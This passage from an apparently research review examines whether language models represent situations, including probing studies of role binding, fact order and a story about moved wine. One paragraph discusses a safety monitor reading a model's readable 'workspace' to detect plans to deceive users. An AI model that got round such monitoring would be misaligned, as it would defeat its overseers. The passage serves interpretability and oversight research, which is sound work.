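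The measured changes followed this pattern in all fourteen models that Zhou tested. Sentences with two subjects show that the address depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When a question was about such a person, the hidden state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases in the three main models.

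Zhou then calculated the average change from one address to another and added it to the hidden state in new texts with four facts. If a model used addresses, this should make it answer a question about the first fact with the content of, say, the second.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between questions explained by address | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Answers moved to the intended fact | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
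| The same in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Random directions almost never had this effect. The effect was limited to the late-middle layers and ended abruptly in Gemma, where the success rate in a related test fell from 44.3% to zero between one layer and the next. Beyond that point, the hidden state contains the answer itself.

These results count against sameness under rewording, because merely reordering the facts changes the hidden state. They don't count against binding, because the model must already have matched Bob to the second fact to reach it from the name "Bob". An address can also lead to a well-organised record. With facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the hidden state depended both on the fact and on whether the question asked who loves or who is loved, so it reflected roles as well as order.

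The experiments don't cover updating. If Bob eats a pear in the second sentence and a fig in the sixth, answering "What did Bob eat last?" requires more than an address for Bob's fact. The results mean that a probe trained on questions about a story could succeed by reading an address, so researchers would have to vary the order of the facts to prevent this.

### Who put the wine in the garage?

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested a model's answers about stories in which the situation changes. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The researchers used 192 such stories and compared the probabilities the model gave to the right and wrong completions for each question.

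By the end of its main training, the open-weight model Olmo 2 13B did well at identifying where the object started, where it ended up, and who had moved it. But throughout training, it favoured Marta over David when completing "The person who put the wine in the garage was". It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although Marta had moved the wine herself.

The correct answers about locations suggest that the model keeps track of the change. The error about David is a binding error, and the wording of the story may contribute to it. Marta takes the wine out of the garage, so her sentence mentions the garage too, and a model that links people to places named in the same sentence would connect both Marta and David with it. Without a probe, it is impossible to tell whether the hidden states contained the right name, but they might have, since Ding and Zhang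 found that a probe could read the right answer in models that mostly gave the wrong one.

### Roles in the readable part of the hidden state

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of the hidden state that researchers can translate directly into words, because each direction in it raises the model's score for one word. They call this part a workspace and proposed that it contains what the model is thinking about before it answers. If so, a safety monitor could read it. But the monitor would have to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", and the list of active words is the same for both.

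Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace records roles. They wrote 2,400 sentences with pairs such as doctor and nurse, in which either could treat the other. The sentences covered actives and passives, two kinds of rearranged clause and acts of giving, with each role equally often in each position. A linear probe at about 75% depth predicted whether a particular noun, such as "doctor", was the agent. The table shows its accuracy at the end of the sentence:

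| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B (chat version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| All except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Linear probes decode roles less accurately from the workspace than from a random part of the hidden state. Their accuracy on the whole hidden state is about 98%, which suggests that these models combine position with voice, although the word "by" might help with the passives.

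The probes did much worse on new nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs of nouns and tested them on another, accuracy at the full stop was 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute this to the set-up. One difficulty is that the label marks whether a chosen noun is the agent, but nothing at the full stop shows which noun of a new pair the researchers chose. That makes success unlikely, though it doesn't explain a score below chance. At the noun itself, where this problem doesn't arise, accuracy was still only 59% to 64%. This fits the tensor-product account, in which the difference between agent and patient has a different direction for each noun.

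The interventions were less conclusive. Pushing the hidden state along a role direction shifted the answers of the two Gemma models, but it affected binding no more than a push for someone who wasn't in the sentence. A separate check that should have turned one noun into another failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

Removing the ten most active directions of the workspace at the noun reduced the larger Gemma model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing a random part barely reduced it. Dawlah and colleagues count this as the only model in which binding depends on the workspace. But the loss specific to roles, as a share of the original margin, was almost the same in the smaller Gemma model (0.273 compared with 0.275). They set that result aside because the comparison task, which asked about the people's professions, wasn't equally difficult for that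 model.

### From decodable parts to a whole

The table compares the studies by demand.

| Study | Binding | Rewording | Updating | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | yes, for objects and contents | not isolated | final state only | yes, for empty beakers |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | yes, in small networks | mostly | untested | suggestive |
| Tehenan and colleagues | not shown | not shown | untested | reported for relation words |
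| Yamakoshi and colleagues | for one pronoun | synonyms only | untested | yes, where the answer is right |
| Zhou | yes | fails when facts change order | untested | yes |
| Rivière and colleagues | fails for who first placed the object | fails with "thinks" | works for locations | answers only |
| Dawlah and colleagues | yes, outside the workspace | across constructions, but weak for new nouns | untested | unclear |

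Decoding each component separately does not show that a model represents the whole situation, for two reasons. First, separate probes don't test whether the components they find belong to the same event, as in the example of the guard and the nurse. Second, the studies that do test this leave out most of the components. None of them probes for whether an event is denied, which of two events came first, or which caused the other. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS show that a model can use binding, but only for grammatical positions in single sentences.

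A short text could test all four demands at once: "The guard left but the nurse did not. An hour later they swapped places." The last sentence names nobody, so a probe at the final full stop can recover who is in the building only if the model has combined both sentences. Half of the texts would instead end with "An hour later nothing had changed", and half would swap the guard and the nurse. As with position and voice, neither the ending nor who left first would then predict the answer alone. New wordings would test whether the representation stays the same, and moving the final hidden state into another text would test whether the model uses it. Either person could plausibly leave, which matters because models also encode how plausible an event is.

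### People's situation models are incomplete too

One reply to the negative results is that people don't meet the same standard either. Few readers of a detective story could say where every character was at noon. People also keep traces of how a text presented information. Zhou cites psychological research showing that readers retrieve the first-mentioned participant most easily, and the fact addresses have a similar bias. In Qwen, the intervention reached the first fact in 82% to 95% of cases and reached facts near the middle of the list less often.

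This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete record. By that standard, the 53.8% of whole situations that Li and colleagues recovered from T5 is not a failure, and an effect of order of mention doesn't rule out a situation model. The reply is weaker for details that people seldom get wrong. For example, few readers of the wine story would think Marta had put the wine in the garage.

When researchers have given people and models the same task, people have done much better. Yamakoshi and colleagues measured how often each preferred the right person in both sentences of a pair like the one about Paul and George. People did so for 94.1% of the pairs, ALBERT for 31.5%, and GPT-4, the best model the researchers tested in 2023, for 67.3% when it reasoned step by step. Newer models may have closed that gap, but the interventions that suggested a situation model were done on ALBERT.
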